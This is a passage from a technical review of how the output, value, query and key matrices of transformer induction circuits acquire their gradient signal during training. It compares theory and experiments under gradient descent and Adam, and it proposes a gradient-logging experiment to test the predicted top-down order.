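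In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained networks with only one attention layer to output the previous token at every position. The tokens were random, so a network could succeed only by copying, and the loss directly rewarded the copying pattern. With ordinary softmax attention, networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences attended uniformly, while those trained on more attended almost entirely to the previous token, with hardly any intermediate cases.

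With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the change was more gradual. The network first learned to average the whole context, and the copying pattern then emerged slowly as the amount of data increased. The theory of Lavie and colleagues explains the difference. With softmax, uniform attention and copying are competing solutions, and which one is better changes abruptly at a critical amount of data that grows roughly like $T\ln^2T$. With linear attention, the preferred solution moves continuously from uniform attention towards copying.

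These thresholds are amounts of data, with a separate network for each amount, so they do not show when a head forms within one training run. They do show that a sharp transition to previous-token attention does not require an interaction between two layers. If the same is true over training time, the sudden appearance of a previous-token head in a larger model would not be enough to show that the second layer triggered it. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether a second layer changes the transition.

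### The heads of a two-layer language model

The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) is well suited to studying the order in training on text. It has two attention layers with eight heads each, about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues studied the same model over 50,000 training steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They list two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second, as Hoogland and colleagues had identified. They divide training into five stages and report that the induction circuit forms in the third and fourth, which end at about steps 9,000 and 17,500.

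The study's own measurements use susceptibilities. A susceptibility describes how the loss on one possible next token varies with the overall loss when only one head's weights are perturbed. Its sign indicates whether the head helps predict the token or suppress it. At step 900, one pattern shared by all 16 heads accounted for 98.8 percent of the variation between tokens, and types of token such as word beginnings and word endings were barely distinguishable. These types separated rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, before the induction circuit was complete.

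This timing would fit a model whose heads specialise in short-range patterns, such as finishing a word, before they perform induction. The evidence is indirect, because a susceptibility does not show where a head attends. At the end of training, when the specialised heads certainly existed, the shared pattern still accounted for 95.2 percent of the variation, so the measure could easily miss a single head beginning to specialise.

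The stage dates apply to the circuit as a whole, so they don't show whether the previous-token heads formed before the induction heads. Attention patterns for all four heads at closely spaced checkpoints would show the order. Finding out whether the previous-token heads first developed for induction or for short-range prediction would also require blocking their direct path to the output during training.

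## From merged matrices to separate query, key, value and output matrices

Each attention head in an ordinary language model has separate trainable query, key, value and output matrices. Most of the theory so far covers models that have one trainable merged attention matrix per layer and value matrices frozen at random values. Training the factors of a merged matrix separately changes the gradients, because each factor's gradient depends on the size of the other.

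### How each factor scales the other's gradient

Write the merged attention matrix as $A=W_K^\top W_Q$, so that position $t$ gives position $s$ the score $x_s^\top A x_t$, and let $G=\nabla_A L$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_Q}L=W_K\,G,\qquad \nabla_{W_K}L=W_Q\,G^\top .$$

For the product $B=W_OW_V$, with $H=\nabla_B L$, it likewise gives

$$\nabla_{W_O}L=H\,W_V^\top,\qquad \nabla_{W_V}L=W_O^\top H .$$

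When both matrices in a product start at zero, neither receives a gradient, so both stay at zero. A head whose query and key matrices both started at zero, for example, would attend uniformly throughout training. A zero matrix does receive a gradient if the other matrix is nonzero. The three-step derivation can start its trainable matrices at zero because each is multiplied by a fixed, nonzero matrix (the identity for the key matrices and a random value matrix for $W_O^2$).

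Small factors have a milder version of the same problem. Take a single number $a=kq$, and suppose that raising $a$ lowers the loss at a constant rate $g$. A merged $a$ grows at rate $g$. With separate factors, $k$ grows at rate $gq$ and $q$ at rate $gk$, so

$$\frac{da}{dt}=g\,(k^2+q^2).$$

If both factors start at 0.01, then $a$ starts at 0.0001 and at first grows 5,000 times more slowly than the merged number. Its growth is exponential, so $a$ reaches 1 after $4.6/g$ units of time, compared with $1/g$ for the merged number. Once $a$ passes 1/2, it grows faster than the merged number would.

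Real models start with weights small enough to put them in the slow range. In a head with 64 dimensions and starting weights of standard deviation 0.02, both common choices, the gradient norm of the query matrix is typically about $0.02\sqrt{64}=0.16$ times that of $A$. Training the two factors then increases the signal in $A$ about a twentieth as fast as training $A$ directly would. This estimate leaves out the usual division of attention scores by $\sqrt{64}$, which slows the increase further. A small gradient on the query matrix may therefore mean only that the key matrix is small.

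Factorization by itself delays whichever product starts smaller, at either end of the circuit. However, if the output and value matrices start small, they also delay the attention matrices, which start learning only after the output does.

### Storing the same associations in two factors

Bietti and colleagues argue that a factorized matrix can nonetheless store the same associations as a merged one. Let $W_*=\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$ be the target memory, $d'$ the dimension of the head, and $U_0$ and $V_0$ random starting factors whose entries have variance $1/d$. They consider

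$$U=U_0+\sum_i y_i(V_0x_i)^\top,\qquad V=V_0+\sum_i (U_0^\top y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

Each sum has the form of the update that one gradient step would add to that factor, as the formulas above show. Multiplying out $UV$ gives four terms, two of which, the product of the starting factors and the product of the updates, contribute little to the score of any pair. Each of the two mixed terms adds about $d'/d$ to the score of every correct pair and almost nothing to the others, so $\frac{d}{2d'}UV$ behaves like $W_*$.

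However, the noise now depends on the dimension of the head. Random vectors have inner products of about 0.18 in 32 dimensions and 0.09 in 128. The argument also assumes that updates are about as strong as the random starting values, so it shows what the factors can store after a large step but not when they store it.

Bietti and colleagues found similar recall curves when they trained the full model. This supports the argument, especially since the embeddings, which define the associations, changed during training. But because they froze nothing in this run, it cannot show which matrix depended on which.

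Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length, also affects the size of gradients. In a simple case where it acts directly on the output $Wx$ of a matrix $W$, Bietti and colleagues find that it divides the gradient by $\|Wx\|$ and removes the part that would only lengthen $Wx$. The gradient on $W$ can therefore shrink simply because $W$ has grown. They expect this to matter only later in training, because $Wx$ is nearly orthogonal to every output embedding at the start.

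A second run had four heads in each layer. One first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behavior. Bietti and colleagues warn that extra heads and layers make it harder to identify which matrix learns which association, and that heads can take on different roles in different runs. They recommend intervening on individual components to find out what each has learned. For example, if four heads share the copying, a recall probe on one head's output matrix could stay low while the layer as a whole copies perfectly.

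### The relative speed of the two halves of a head

In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) directly compared merged and factorized training in a model with one attention layer. Their synthetic data had four classes of sequence, each with a different next token to predict. Each class had ten informative tokens that occurred in no other class, and all four classes shared ten common tokens. Vashisht and Ramaswamy merged or factorized the query-key and output-value halves of the head independently, which gave four versions of the model.

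All four versions predicted well. Those with a merged output-value half concentrated attention on the informative tokens, while the version with both halves factorized made many correct predictions with little attention to those tokens.

To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on informative tokens and trained only the output-value half. The factorized version brought the loss close to zero with a share of 0.2, and raising the share beyond 0.4 hardly helped. The merged version learned more slowly, so it had more remaining error that a higher share could reduce.

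Factorization sped up learning here, whereas it slowed the start of the scalar example. The paper's theory accounts for both. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the difference $W_O^\top W_O-W_VW_V^\top$. If this difference starts at zero, the product $B=W_OW_V$ follows

$$\frac{dB}{dt}=-\Big[H\,(B^\top B)^{1/2}+(BB^\top)^{1/2}H\Big].$$

The effective learning rate is proportional to the size of $B$, so a factorized matrix learns slowly at first and quickly toward the end. The same is true of the query-key half.

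For merged matrices that start at zero, they reduce training to two numbers: $\mu_{OV}$, the strength of the output-value matrix, and $\mu_{QK}$, the score that attention gives to informative tokens. Let $M$ be the number of classes, $b$ the number of informative tokens per class, and $m$ and $n$ the numbers of informative and common positions in a sequence. If $c$ is the share of attention on informative tokens and $\eta_{OV}$ and $\eta_{QK}$ are the learning rates, then

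$$\frac{d\mu_{OV}}{dt}=\frac{\eta_{OV}\,c}{b\,(e^{c\mu_{OV}}+M-1)},\qquad \frac{d\mu_{QK}}{dt}=\frac{\eta_{QK}\,(M-1)\,c\,(1-c)\,\mu_{OV}}{Mb^2\,(e^{c\mu_{OV}}+M-1)} .$$

The second rate is zero while $\mu_{OV}$ is zero, so attention again starts to learn only after the output does. Later, while $c$ stays clearly below 1, $\mu_{OV}$ grows like $\log t$ and $\mu_{QK}$ like $(\eta_{QK}/\eta_{OV})\log^2t$.

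The faster growth rate does not mean that attention takes the lead. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

$$\mu_{QK}+\frac mn\big(e^{\mu_{QK}}-1\big)=\frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}\cdot\frac{M-1}{2Mb}\,\mu_{OV}^2 ,$$

which has the same form as the relation between the two attention strengths in Muşat and colleagues' proof. With the values in the paper's simulations ($M=5$, $b=50$, $m=5$, $n=50$) and equal learning rates, $\mu_{QK}$ never catches up. If the query-key half learns 100 times as fast, $\mu_{QK}$ is ahead only while both numbers are between about 1.5 and 5. A threshold of 1/2 would still put the output-value half first.

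The ratio has a much larger effect on what the trained model attends to. Solving the equations up to a loss of 0.01 gives:

| $\eta_{QK}/\eta_{OV}$ | $\mu_{OV}$ | $\mu_{QK}$ | Attention on informative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 1 | 17 | 1.7 | 36% |
| 100 | 6 | 5.5 | 96% |

Uniform attention would put 9 percent of the attention weight on the informative tokens. The model can reach the same loss with either a strong output and diffuse attention or a weaker output and sharp attention.

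Vashisht and Ramaswamy found the same tendency on real text when they raised only the query-key learning rate. In a six-layer model answering questions from the SQuAD dataset, multiplying that rate by 20 increased the share of examples in which most of the attention was on relevant tokens from 13 to 43 percent. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, barely changed (56.1 compared with 56.9).

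The theory covers only one layer, so it has no previous-token head and cannot predict which of an induction circuit's two attention matrices receives gradient signal first. The trade-off also shouldn't carry over fully to induction. A strong enough output matrix can solve the class task with nearly uniform attention. In a long context, however, a uniform average cannot be used to identify which token followed the trigger, whatever the output matrix, so the error that trains the attention matrices remains until attention picks out that token.

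### Leading gradient terms when everything trains together

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an attention-only transformer in which the value matrices are also trained. The model can have several layers, all trained at the same time by gradient descent on natural text. Each layer has a merged key-query matrix and a value matrix that also serves as the head's output matrix. The paper uses the term "output matrix" for the final readout, which turns the residual stream into next-token scores.

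They expand each matrix in powers of the learning rate $\eta$ and keep the leading term. Starting from zero, the coefficients after $s$ steps are as follows, where $t=s\eta$:

| Matrix | First moves at | Coefficient after $s$ steps | Growth over many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | step 1 | $s\eta$ | $t$ |
| Value | step 2 | $\binom s2\eta^2$ | $t^2/2$ |
| Attention | step 3 | $\big(3\binom s4+2\binom s3\big)\eta^4$ | $t^4/8$ |

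The fourth power arises because the gradient on an attention matrix contains the product of the readout and the value matrix. After two steps these have coefficients $2\eta$ and $\eta^2$, so the third step adds a term of size $\eta\cdot2\eta\cdot\eta^2=2\eta^4$ to the attention matrix. At $t=0.1$, the three coefficients are 0.1, 0.005 and about 0.00001.

This order is top-down, with one more stage than in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, because the value matrix must first grow from zero. In their model, the random value matrix let the second-layer attention matrix grow in proportion to $t^2$.

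However, the theorem gives no order among the attention matrices. All layers have the same leading term because each can affect the prediction directly through the residual stream. At this stage, the readout learns which token tends to follow which, and the attention matrices learn which earlier tokens generally help to predict the next one, neither of which is induction. Counting powers in the paper's gradient formulas gives an order of at most $t^9$ for the part of the first layer's gradient that passes through the second layer's attention scores. The first layer's contribution to an induction circuit would therefore start to grow no faster than $t^{10}$, which at small $t$ is far below its $t^4$ growth for other purposes.

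The order in which the matrices first move is exact when the weights start at zero. The theorem also covers small random starting values, but its guarantee about size applies to only about five steps with the paper's experimental settings of three layers, 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005. By the fifth step, the error it allows for the attention matrices is over 200 times the largest possible leading term.

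Trained models match the predicted directions much better than this bound suggests. Im and colleagues trained the three-layer model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Over 100 epochs, the cosine similarity between the learned matrices and their leading terms stayed above 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 at the end, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity does not depend on a matrix's magnitude, so these results confirm the direction each matrix learns but not how fast it grows.

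A removal test comes closer to measuring size. Taking the leading term out of one matrix at a time changed the final loss of 5.35 as follows:

| Leading term removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| One attention matrix | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| One value matrix | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Readout | 8.29 |

Im and colleagues note that this ranking agrees with the predicted sizes. The readout result is weak evidence, since removing most of what the readout has learned should return any model to roughly chance level (a loss of 8.0 for 3,000 words), no matter when the readout learned it. The attention result is more informative, because the attention matrices' leading terms still contributed almost nothing after 3,200 steps, when the value matrices already mattered a good deal.

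They also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public training checkpoints. Early in training, its attention weights had token correlations close to the predicted ones in every layer but the first. They examined individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24, and those in layer 2 approached the predicted pattern most slowly. This loosely fits a top-down order, but the pattern concerns general word associations, not induction.

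### How Adam separates gradient order from movement order

Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, not with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Apart from a correction in the first steps, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-8}$, that *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) describes as a stability parameter. For a steady gradient $g$, the step is $\eta\,|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$. A gradient of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.000001 therefore both produce a step of about $\eta$. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) uses the same approximation for key and query matrices, whose updates then have a size set by the learning rate.

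This matters because gradient sizes vary widely within a transformer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists attention projections among the parameter groups whose gradient scales can differ sharply. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) multiplied all attention scores by a constant, among other changes, to make SGD competitive with Adam. This constant also multiplies the gradient on the merged attention matrix. With these changes, SGD came close to Adam's results in translation and sometimes exceeded them.

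Adam can almost remove the delays between the matrices. In an idealised induction circuit, the strengths of $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$ are three numbers that start at exactly zero, and their gradients are noise-free and stay far above $\epsilon$ once they appear. The strengths first move at steps 1, 2 and 3, just as under gradient descent, but each then grows by about $\eta$ per step. With $\eta=0.001$, they reach 1/2 at about steps 500, 501 and 502, even though their gradients could differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Adam also removes the slow start of the scalar example, because $k$ and $q$ each grow by about $\eta$ per step, however small the other is.

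Gradients are noisy, and the noise increases $v$. If a gradient averages $10^{-6}$ but fluctuates by $10^{-4}$ between batches, its average step is only about 1 percent of $\eta$. The average step under Adam therefore depends more on how consistent the gradient is than on how large it is. The attention matrices could still learn late under Adam, because their early gradients contain little consistent signal, but they would keep changing in the meantime.

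*ResiDual* (2023) shows that Adam's update is ill-conditioned when gradients vanish, meaning that a tiny change in the gradient can change the update a lot. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-9}$ produces only 9 percent of a full step, while one of $10^{-7}$ produces 91 percent.

Large updates are therefore poor evidence of learning. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with Muon, an optimiser that equalises the singular values of each update. In reinforcement learning on language models, where gradients are especially noisy, Muon raised noisy directions to the same size as informative ones, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, improved accuracy in the same setting. With an optimiser like Muon, an attention matrix that has not yet received its gradient signal could likewise change a lot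 without storing anything useful.

Most of the experimental evidence for the order, including the freezing experiments, comes from training with SGD. Zucchet and colleagues measured a plateau under Adam, which suggests that Adam does not eliminate the wait, but they did not time the individual matrices.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy come closest to a direct test of Adam's effect. They state that adaptive optimisation alone does not sharpen attention, because it treats all parameter groups equally. Their main text says they trained all the real-text models with AdamW, although the appendix gives SGD for one of the three datasets. Attention became much sharper only when they also raised the query-key learning rate. But they did not compare AdamW with SGD on the same task. Equal treatment could itself speed up the query and key matrices relative to SGD, because their smaller gradients would produce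 smaller steps under SGD. To separate gradient order from movement order, researchers would need to train models on the same induction task with both optimisers and record each matrix's gradient signal, update size and recall at every step.

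## Whether measured gradient norms reproduce the predicted order

The most direct check of the predicted top-down order would be to record the gradient of each matrix while an induction circuit forms. A limited arXiv search found no training run with such a record, though one may exist on OpenReview, in code repositories or on forums, which the search did not cover. Researchers have measured the gradients of individual matrices on other tasks, at initialisation and in finished models. Those measurements are relevant to whether the output side of a head learns before its attention, but they cannot show which of the circuit's two attention matrices learns first.

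### What a log should show if the theory is right

Suppose that $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$ start at zero and train together by plain gradient descent on the population loss. Their strengths at first grow in proportion to $t$, $t^2$ and $t^4$, respectively. The signal on a matrix is the rate at which its strength grows, so at first the signal should be constant for $W_O^2$, proportional to $t$ for $W_K^2$ and proportional to $t^3$ for $W_K^1$. Between steps 100 and 200, the signal on $W_K^2$ should double and the signal on $W_K^1$ should grow about eightfold, as long as all the strengths are still small.

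Under an idealised, noise-free Adam, each strength grows by about the same amount per step. The signal on $W_K^1$ is proportional to the product of the other two strengths, so it should grow like $t^2$, or fourfold between the same steps.

| Matrix | Early signal, gradient descent | Early signal, idealised Adam | Gradient during the drop in loss (ten-pair example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_O^2$ | constant | constant | 0.14 |
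| $W_K^2$ | $t$ | $t$ | 0.25 |
| $W_K^1$ | $t^3$ | $t^2$ | 0.32 |

The last column comes from Muşat and colleagues' equations for joint training. Ranking the matrices by these peaks would give the reverse of the order in which they learned.

In this idealised run, the raw gradient norms would still show which matrix starts first, because each attention matrix's gradient is exactly zero until the matrices above it have changed. But real runs start from random weights and use small batches, so all three norms are nonzero from the first step.

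### Value matrices that grow first in a topic model

Li, Li and Risteski (2023) argue in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* that the value matrix has a much larger gradient than the key and query matrices early in training. They support this with a formula and plots of weight norms, but do not report measured gradient norms.

Li and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to fill in masked words in synthetic documents of 100 to 150 words, drawn from ten topics of ten words each. All the weights started near zero and were trained together. During the first 400 steps, the norm of the value matrix rose while the key and query norms stayed close to zero. From step 400 to step 1,000, the key and query norms grew and the value norm levelled off. A model with four layers of four heads, trained on Wikipedia, showed the same two stages less clearly, with the change at about step 100. The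 paper reports the same approximate timing for all four layers, so this run can't be used to determine whether the attention matrices in one layer grew before those in another.

Their explanation is that the gradient on the key matrix contains the query matrix, which is near zero, while the gradient on the value matrix contains only the attention weights, which sum to one. The key gradient actually contains two small matrices. With one-hot embeddings $X$ and attention weights $A$, their model outputs $W_VXA$ plus a bias. If $E$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to this output, then

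$$\nabla_{W_V}L=E\,(XA)^\top,\qquad \nabla_{A}L=X^\top W_V^\top E .$$

The key gradient passes through $\nabla_AL$, so it is proportional to $W_V$ as well as to $W_Q$. Halving all the starting weights would leave the first value gradient almost unchanged and divide the first key gradient by four.

Only the factor $W_V$ is the dependence that the top-down theory describes, since $W_V$ acts as the output matrix here. The factor $W_Q$ is a side effect of training the query and key matrices separately, and it would delay attention even if the value matrix already worked. Both factors start near zero in these runs, so the plots don't show how much each contributes to the delay. Starting $W_V$ at its trained value and the query and key matrices near zero would show how much of the delay remains.

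Attention also matters little for this task, because a document's topics depend on which words it contains, not their order. Li and colleagues found that training only the value matrix under uniform attention reached a loss only slightly above that of joint training. Attention matters far more for an induction head. Li and colleagues also say that the two stages are usually not visible with common default settings.

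Weight norms are also an incomplete record of learning because they don't capture rotation. The value matrix kept rotating after its norm had levelled off, with its entries changing at every step.

### Query and key gradients at initialisation

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* proves that query and key gradients vanish at initialisation when attention is uniform and all tokens have identical representations. In an untrained induction circuit, attention is roughly uniform but the token representations are not identical, and the size of the gradients depends heavily on whether they are.

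Let $S$ be the output of an attention layer, $T$ the number of tokens, $d$ the dimension, $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of the input entries and $\rho$ the correlation between different tokens. For Gaussian inputs and standard random weights, the paper gives

$$\mathbb E\Big\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\Big\|_F^2=\sigma_x^2d^2\big(1+\rho(T-1)\big),\qquad \mathbb E\Big\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\Big\|_F^2=\sigma_x^6\,\frac{T-1}{T}(1-\rho)^2d\,(T+d),$$

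and the key matrix behaves like the query matrix. With $T=256$, $d=512$ and $\sigma_x=1$, the ratio of the two norms is as follows:

| Correlation between tokens | Value norm divided by query norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 124 |
| 1 | query norm is zero |

If the tokens are uncorrelated, the query matrix has the slightly larger norm. Uniform attention alone therefore does not make the attention gradients small.

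Correlation grows with depth because each layer of uniform attention adds the same average to every position. For 256 distinct, orthogonal tokens, the paper's formulas for a simplified transformer without layer normalisation give a correlation of 0.004 at the input of the second layer. With 65 equally common tokens, repeats would raise it to about 0.03, and the value norm would be two to three times the query norm. After 12 layers, the correlation for distinct tokens would be 0.94, and with rescaled inputs the value norm would be about 200 times the query norm.

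Even in deep models, this collapse depends on the setup. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports no collapse with a standard initialisation and dropout, and *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) identifies strong residual connections as the main protection. Where the collapse occurs, query and key gradients shrink from the first layer to the last. Early attention layers would then have larger query and key gradient norms at initialisation than late ones, the opposite of the top-down order.

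These formulas also concern the derivative of the layer's output, not of the loss. In their general form, the squared norm of the query gradient is proportional to the variance of the initial value weights, while the norm of the value gradient doesn't depend on that variance. The induction circuit has the same one-way dependence. Ordinary random value weights give the query matrix a sizeable gradient, but that gradient doesn't point in a useful direction.

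### Gradient norms through a sudden transition

The closest substitute for the missing log comes from image classification. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) trained seven-layer vision transformers on images made of four parts: two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. The correct answer was the class of the top-right clothing if the digits matched, and the class of the bottom-left clothing if they didn't. A model that ignores the digits and picks one of the two pictures at random gets 40 to 55 percent right. The transformers typically stayed at that accuracy for a long time and then suddenly learned to compare the digits, or never did.

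Hoffmann and colleagues studied a task in which, as in the induction circuit, the loss depends only on the final answer, so the model has to learn where to attend without being trained on that step directly. They recorded the gradient norms of the query, key and value matrices throughout training. In the first layer, the query and key norms were about 3 to 10 times smaller than the value norm. The value norm was the largest of the three in every layer, both before and after the transition.

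This agrees with the theory's prediction that the output side comes before attention. But it compares matrices within a layer, and the theory's distinctive claim is about two attention matrices in different layers. Hoffmann and colleagues also used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which favors gradients spread over many entries.

Next, they tested whether the imbalance in norms was itself the obstacle. At every step, they rescaled the query, key and value gradients in each layer to the same norm. They also tried NormSoftmax, which amplifies attention scores when they differ too little. In a harder version of the task, the digits and the clothing in each row randomly swapped places.

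| Change to training | Successful runs | Average epoch of the transition | Successful runs, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Equal gradient norms | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

Equal norms helped on the original task but not on the harder one. They were also sensitive to the learning-rate schedule. Across 36 runs with different schedules, 5 succeeded with equal norms, compared with 4 with unchanged training and all 36 with NormSoftmax.

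Hoffmann and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the gradients by image region, using the derivatives of each attention layer's output as a stand-in for the full gradients. They found that most of the gradient reaching the keys came from the clothing and very little from the digits, so rescaling it mostly amplified the part that improved clothing recognition. The key gradient was small, and only a small fraction of it was useful, but that fraction cannot be determined from the norm.

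### Why the norm and the signal differ in practice

Random starting weights cause the same problem in an induction circuit. For many steps, nearly all of the gradient on $W_K^2$ comes from the random scores in the output matrix, so the gradient's norm hardly changes as the signal begins to grow.

Sampling noise adds to the norm as well. If $\bar g$ is the population gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, a batch of $B$ examples gives

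$$\mathbb E\|g_B\|^2=\|\bar g\|^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{B}.$$

If the population gradient has size 0.003, about what $W_K^2$ first receives in the ten-pair example, and the noise has size 1 per example, then a batch of 512 has a typical gradient norm of 0.044, almost all of it noise. Reducing the noise to the size of the population gradient would take about 110,000 examples per batch.

To reduce the noise in a measured gradient norm, one has to average the gradients across sentences before taking the norm. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) instead takes the norm for each sentence and then averages the norms, which never cancels the noise, however many sentences one uses. This may suit the paper's purpose, which is to decide which heads to remove from finished models such as BERT by computing separate query, key and value gradient norms for every head.

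Two matrices can also have different gradient norms because of how the network splits a product between them. Multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves every attention score, and so the model's function, unchanged. But it divides the query gradient by 10 and multiplies the key gradient by 10, which changes their ratio a hundredfold. The scale of the input also changes the relative sizes of gradients. By the formulas in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, doubling the input doubles the norm of the value gradient but multiplies that of the query gradient by eight.

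A matrix may also have a large gradient because the loss curves sharply, rather than because the matrix has a lot left to learn. Tomihari and Sato (2025) point out in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* that, near an optimum, the gradient norm of a block of parameters is at most roughly its curvature times its distance from the optimum. In the fine-tuned transformers they studied, blocks with large gradients often had high curvature. Gradient norms also differed more between blocks when layer normalisation came after the residual connection instead of before it. Moving a normalisation layer could therefore change how the matrices rank by gradient norm without changing the order in which a circuit forms.

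Other tasks use the same matrices. For example, the output matrix can also store memorised pairs. A matrix's gradient falls after it has learned, and sometimes rises again when another matrix starts to work. In the ten-pair example, a log that began during the plateau would show the output matrix with the smallest gradient norm of the three.

Logs from large training runs often can't be used to test the predicted order because they record other quantities or cover other periods. *OPEN-1B* (2026) gives the weight norms of the query, key and value matrices by layer over a full pretraining run, along with statistics of the gradient norm. The query and key norms stopped growing at about 120 to 180 billion tokens, which *OPEN-1B* attributes to weight decay, while the value norms kept rising. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.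 If they formed at roughly the same point in the *OPEN-1B* run, the query and key norms stopped growing long after the induction circuit had formed.

### Isolating the signal on an attention matrix

To measure the signal, one needs to know which change to a matrix would improve the circuit. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, derive this direction for the query and key matrices of an induction head. Let $a_{tj}$ be the attention from position $t$ to position $j$, and $j^*$ the position the head should attend to. Then

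$$\nabla_{W_Q}\log a_{tj^*}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_K\Big(x_{j^*}-\sum_j a_{tj}x_j\Big)x_t^\top ,$$

where $d_k$ is the dimension of the head. The result is an outer product of two vectors, a matrix of rank one. One vector is the current position's content. The other contains whatever the right position has more of than the average attended position. This is the gradient of a probe, the attention to one correct position, and not of the training loss. The comparison between the two gives the signal.

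The comparison is easier for the merged matrix $A=W_K^\top W_Q$, because it does not depend on how the head divides the product. Leaving out the constant $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the probe direction $P$ and the loss gradient $G$ are

$$P=\Big(x_{j^*}-\sum_j a_{tj}x_j\Big)x_t^\top,\qquad G=\sum_{s,t}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{st}}\,x_s x_t^\top,$$

where $u_{st}$ is the attention score that position $t$ gives to position $s$. An ordinary training program can compute $G$ from the gradients on the attention scores, even if the model trains $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately. Multiplying $-G$ and $P$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives the rate at which a step along $-G$ would raise the log of the attention to the right position.

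One example does not define the target memory for $W_K^2$. In the sequence m a b k a, the query a should attend to position 3, which contains b, the marker "preceded by a" and the embedding of position 3. $P$ links the query to all three. Across many sequences with a as the trigger, the token after a and its position vary, so for this query only its link to the marker remains in the average. Averaging over all triggers then gives a sum of outer products with the same form as the target memory. If the answer were always at the same position, the average would also contain a positional shortcut.

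For the previous-token head, $j^*$ is $t-1$. Chen, Luo and Pan measure attention to the preceding token on random sequences, so that the probe depends only on position. For the induction head as a whole, they measure how much its output raises the score of the token to be copied.

They use these probes to find influential training examples in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each example, they multiply the gradient of its loss by the gradient of the probe, after correcting for the curvature of the loss. This gives an induction head one score for its query and key matrices together, one for its value matrix and one for its output matrix, which they add together. Reporting the three scores separately for each checkpoint would come close to the missing log. The top 10 percent of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence, so a signal measured on a small batch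 would vary a good deal.

### A test that could settle the question

The simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues is a good starting point, because its frozen embeddings give every matrix a fixed target. A second model would test whether the result also holds with separate query, key, value and output matrices. Both models should train on the same task with plain gradient descent and with Adam, starting from random weights and, where the architecture allows it, from zero. Each setting should have about ten seeds.

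For each of the three matrices, the log needs four quantities at every step:

- the norm of the gradient, averaged over a large batch that is not used for training;
- its projection on the target memory, both as a raw number and as a cosine;
- its consistency, measured as the inner product of the gradients from two independent batches;
- the projection of the actual weight update on the same target.

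The inner product of two independent batch gradients has an expected value of $\|\bar g\|^2$, so the noise term in the formula above drops out. For a $128\times128$ matrix, a gradient in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.008 with any fixed target. Shuffled targets, which link each token or position to a wrong partner, would give a more realistic baseline. The signal on a matrix begins when the projection of its gradient onto the target rises above that baseline and stays there. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes logging the cosine between each layer's gradient and that layer's current weights. This is a useful precedent for recording direction, but the current weights cannot replace the target because they are mostly random at the start of training.

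The theory predicts that the signal appears first in $W_O^2$, then in $W_K^2$, and last in $W_K^1$. If all six orders were equally likely, the chance of seeing this one in at least six of ten seeds would be about 0.2 percent. In runs that start from zero, the growth rates provide a stricter test, because the order could be right even if the signal on $W_K^1$ did not grow as $t^3$. A different rate would mean that the derivation omits a path through which that matrix receives gradient.

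The order alone doesn't prove that one matrix waits for another. To test this, one can take a checkpoint from the plateau, reset one matrix to its starting values and recompute the gradients of the others without any further training. The derivations predict these changes:

| Matrix reset | Signal on $W_O^2$ | Signal on $W_K^2$ | Signal on $W_K^1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_O^2$ | – | falls to chance | falls to chance |
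| $W_K^2$ | slightly weaker | – | falls to chance |
| $W_K^1$ | slightly weaker | weaker but still present | – |

The checkpoint has to come from before the loss drops. After the drop, resetting any of the matrices would also make the predictions worse, and the larger error would increase the gradients of the other matrices.

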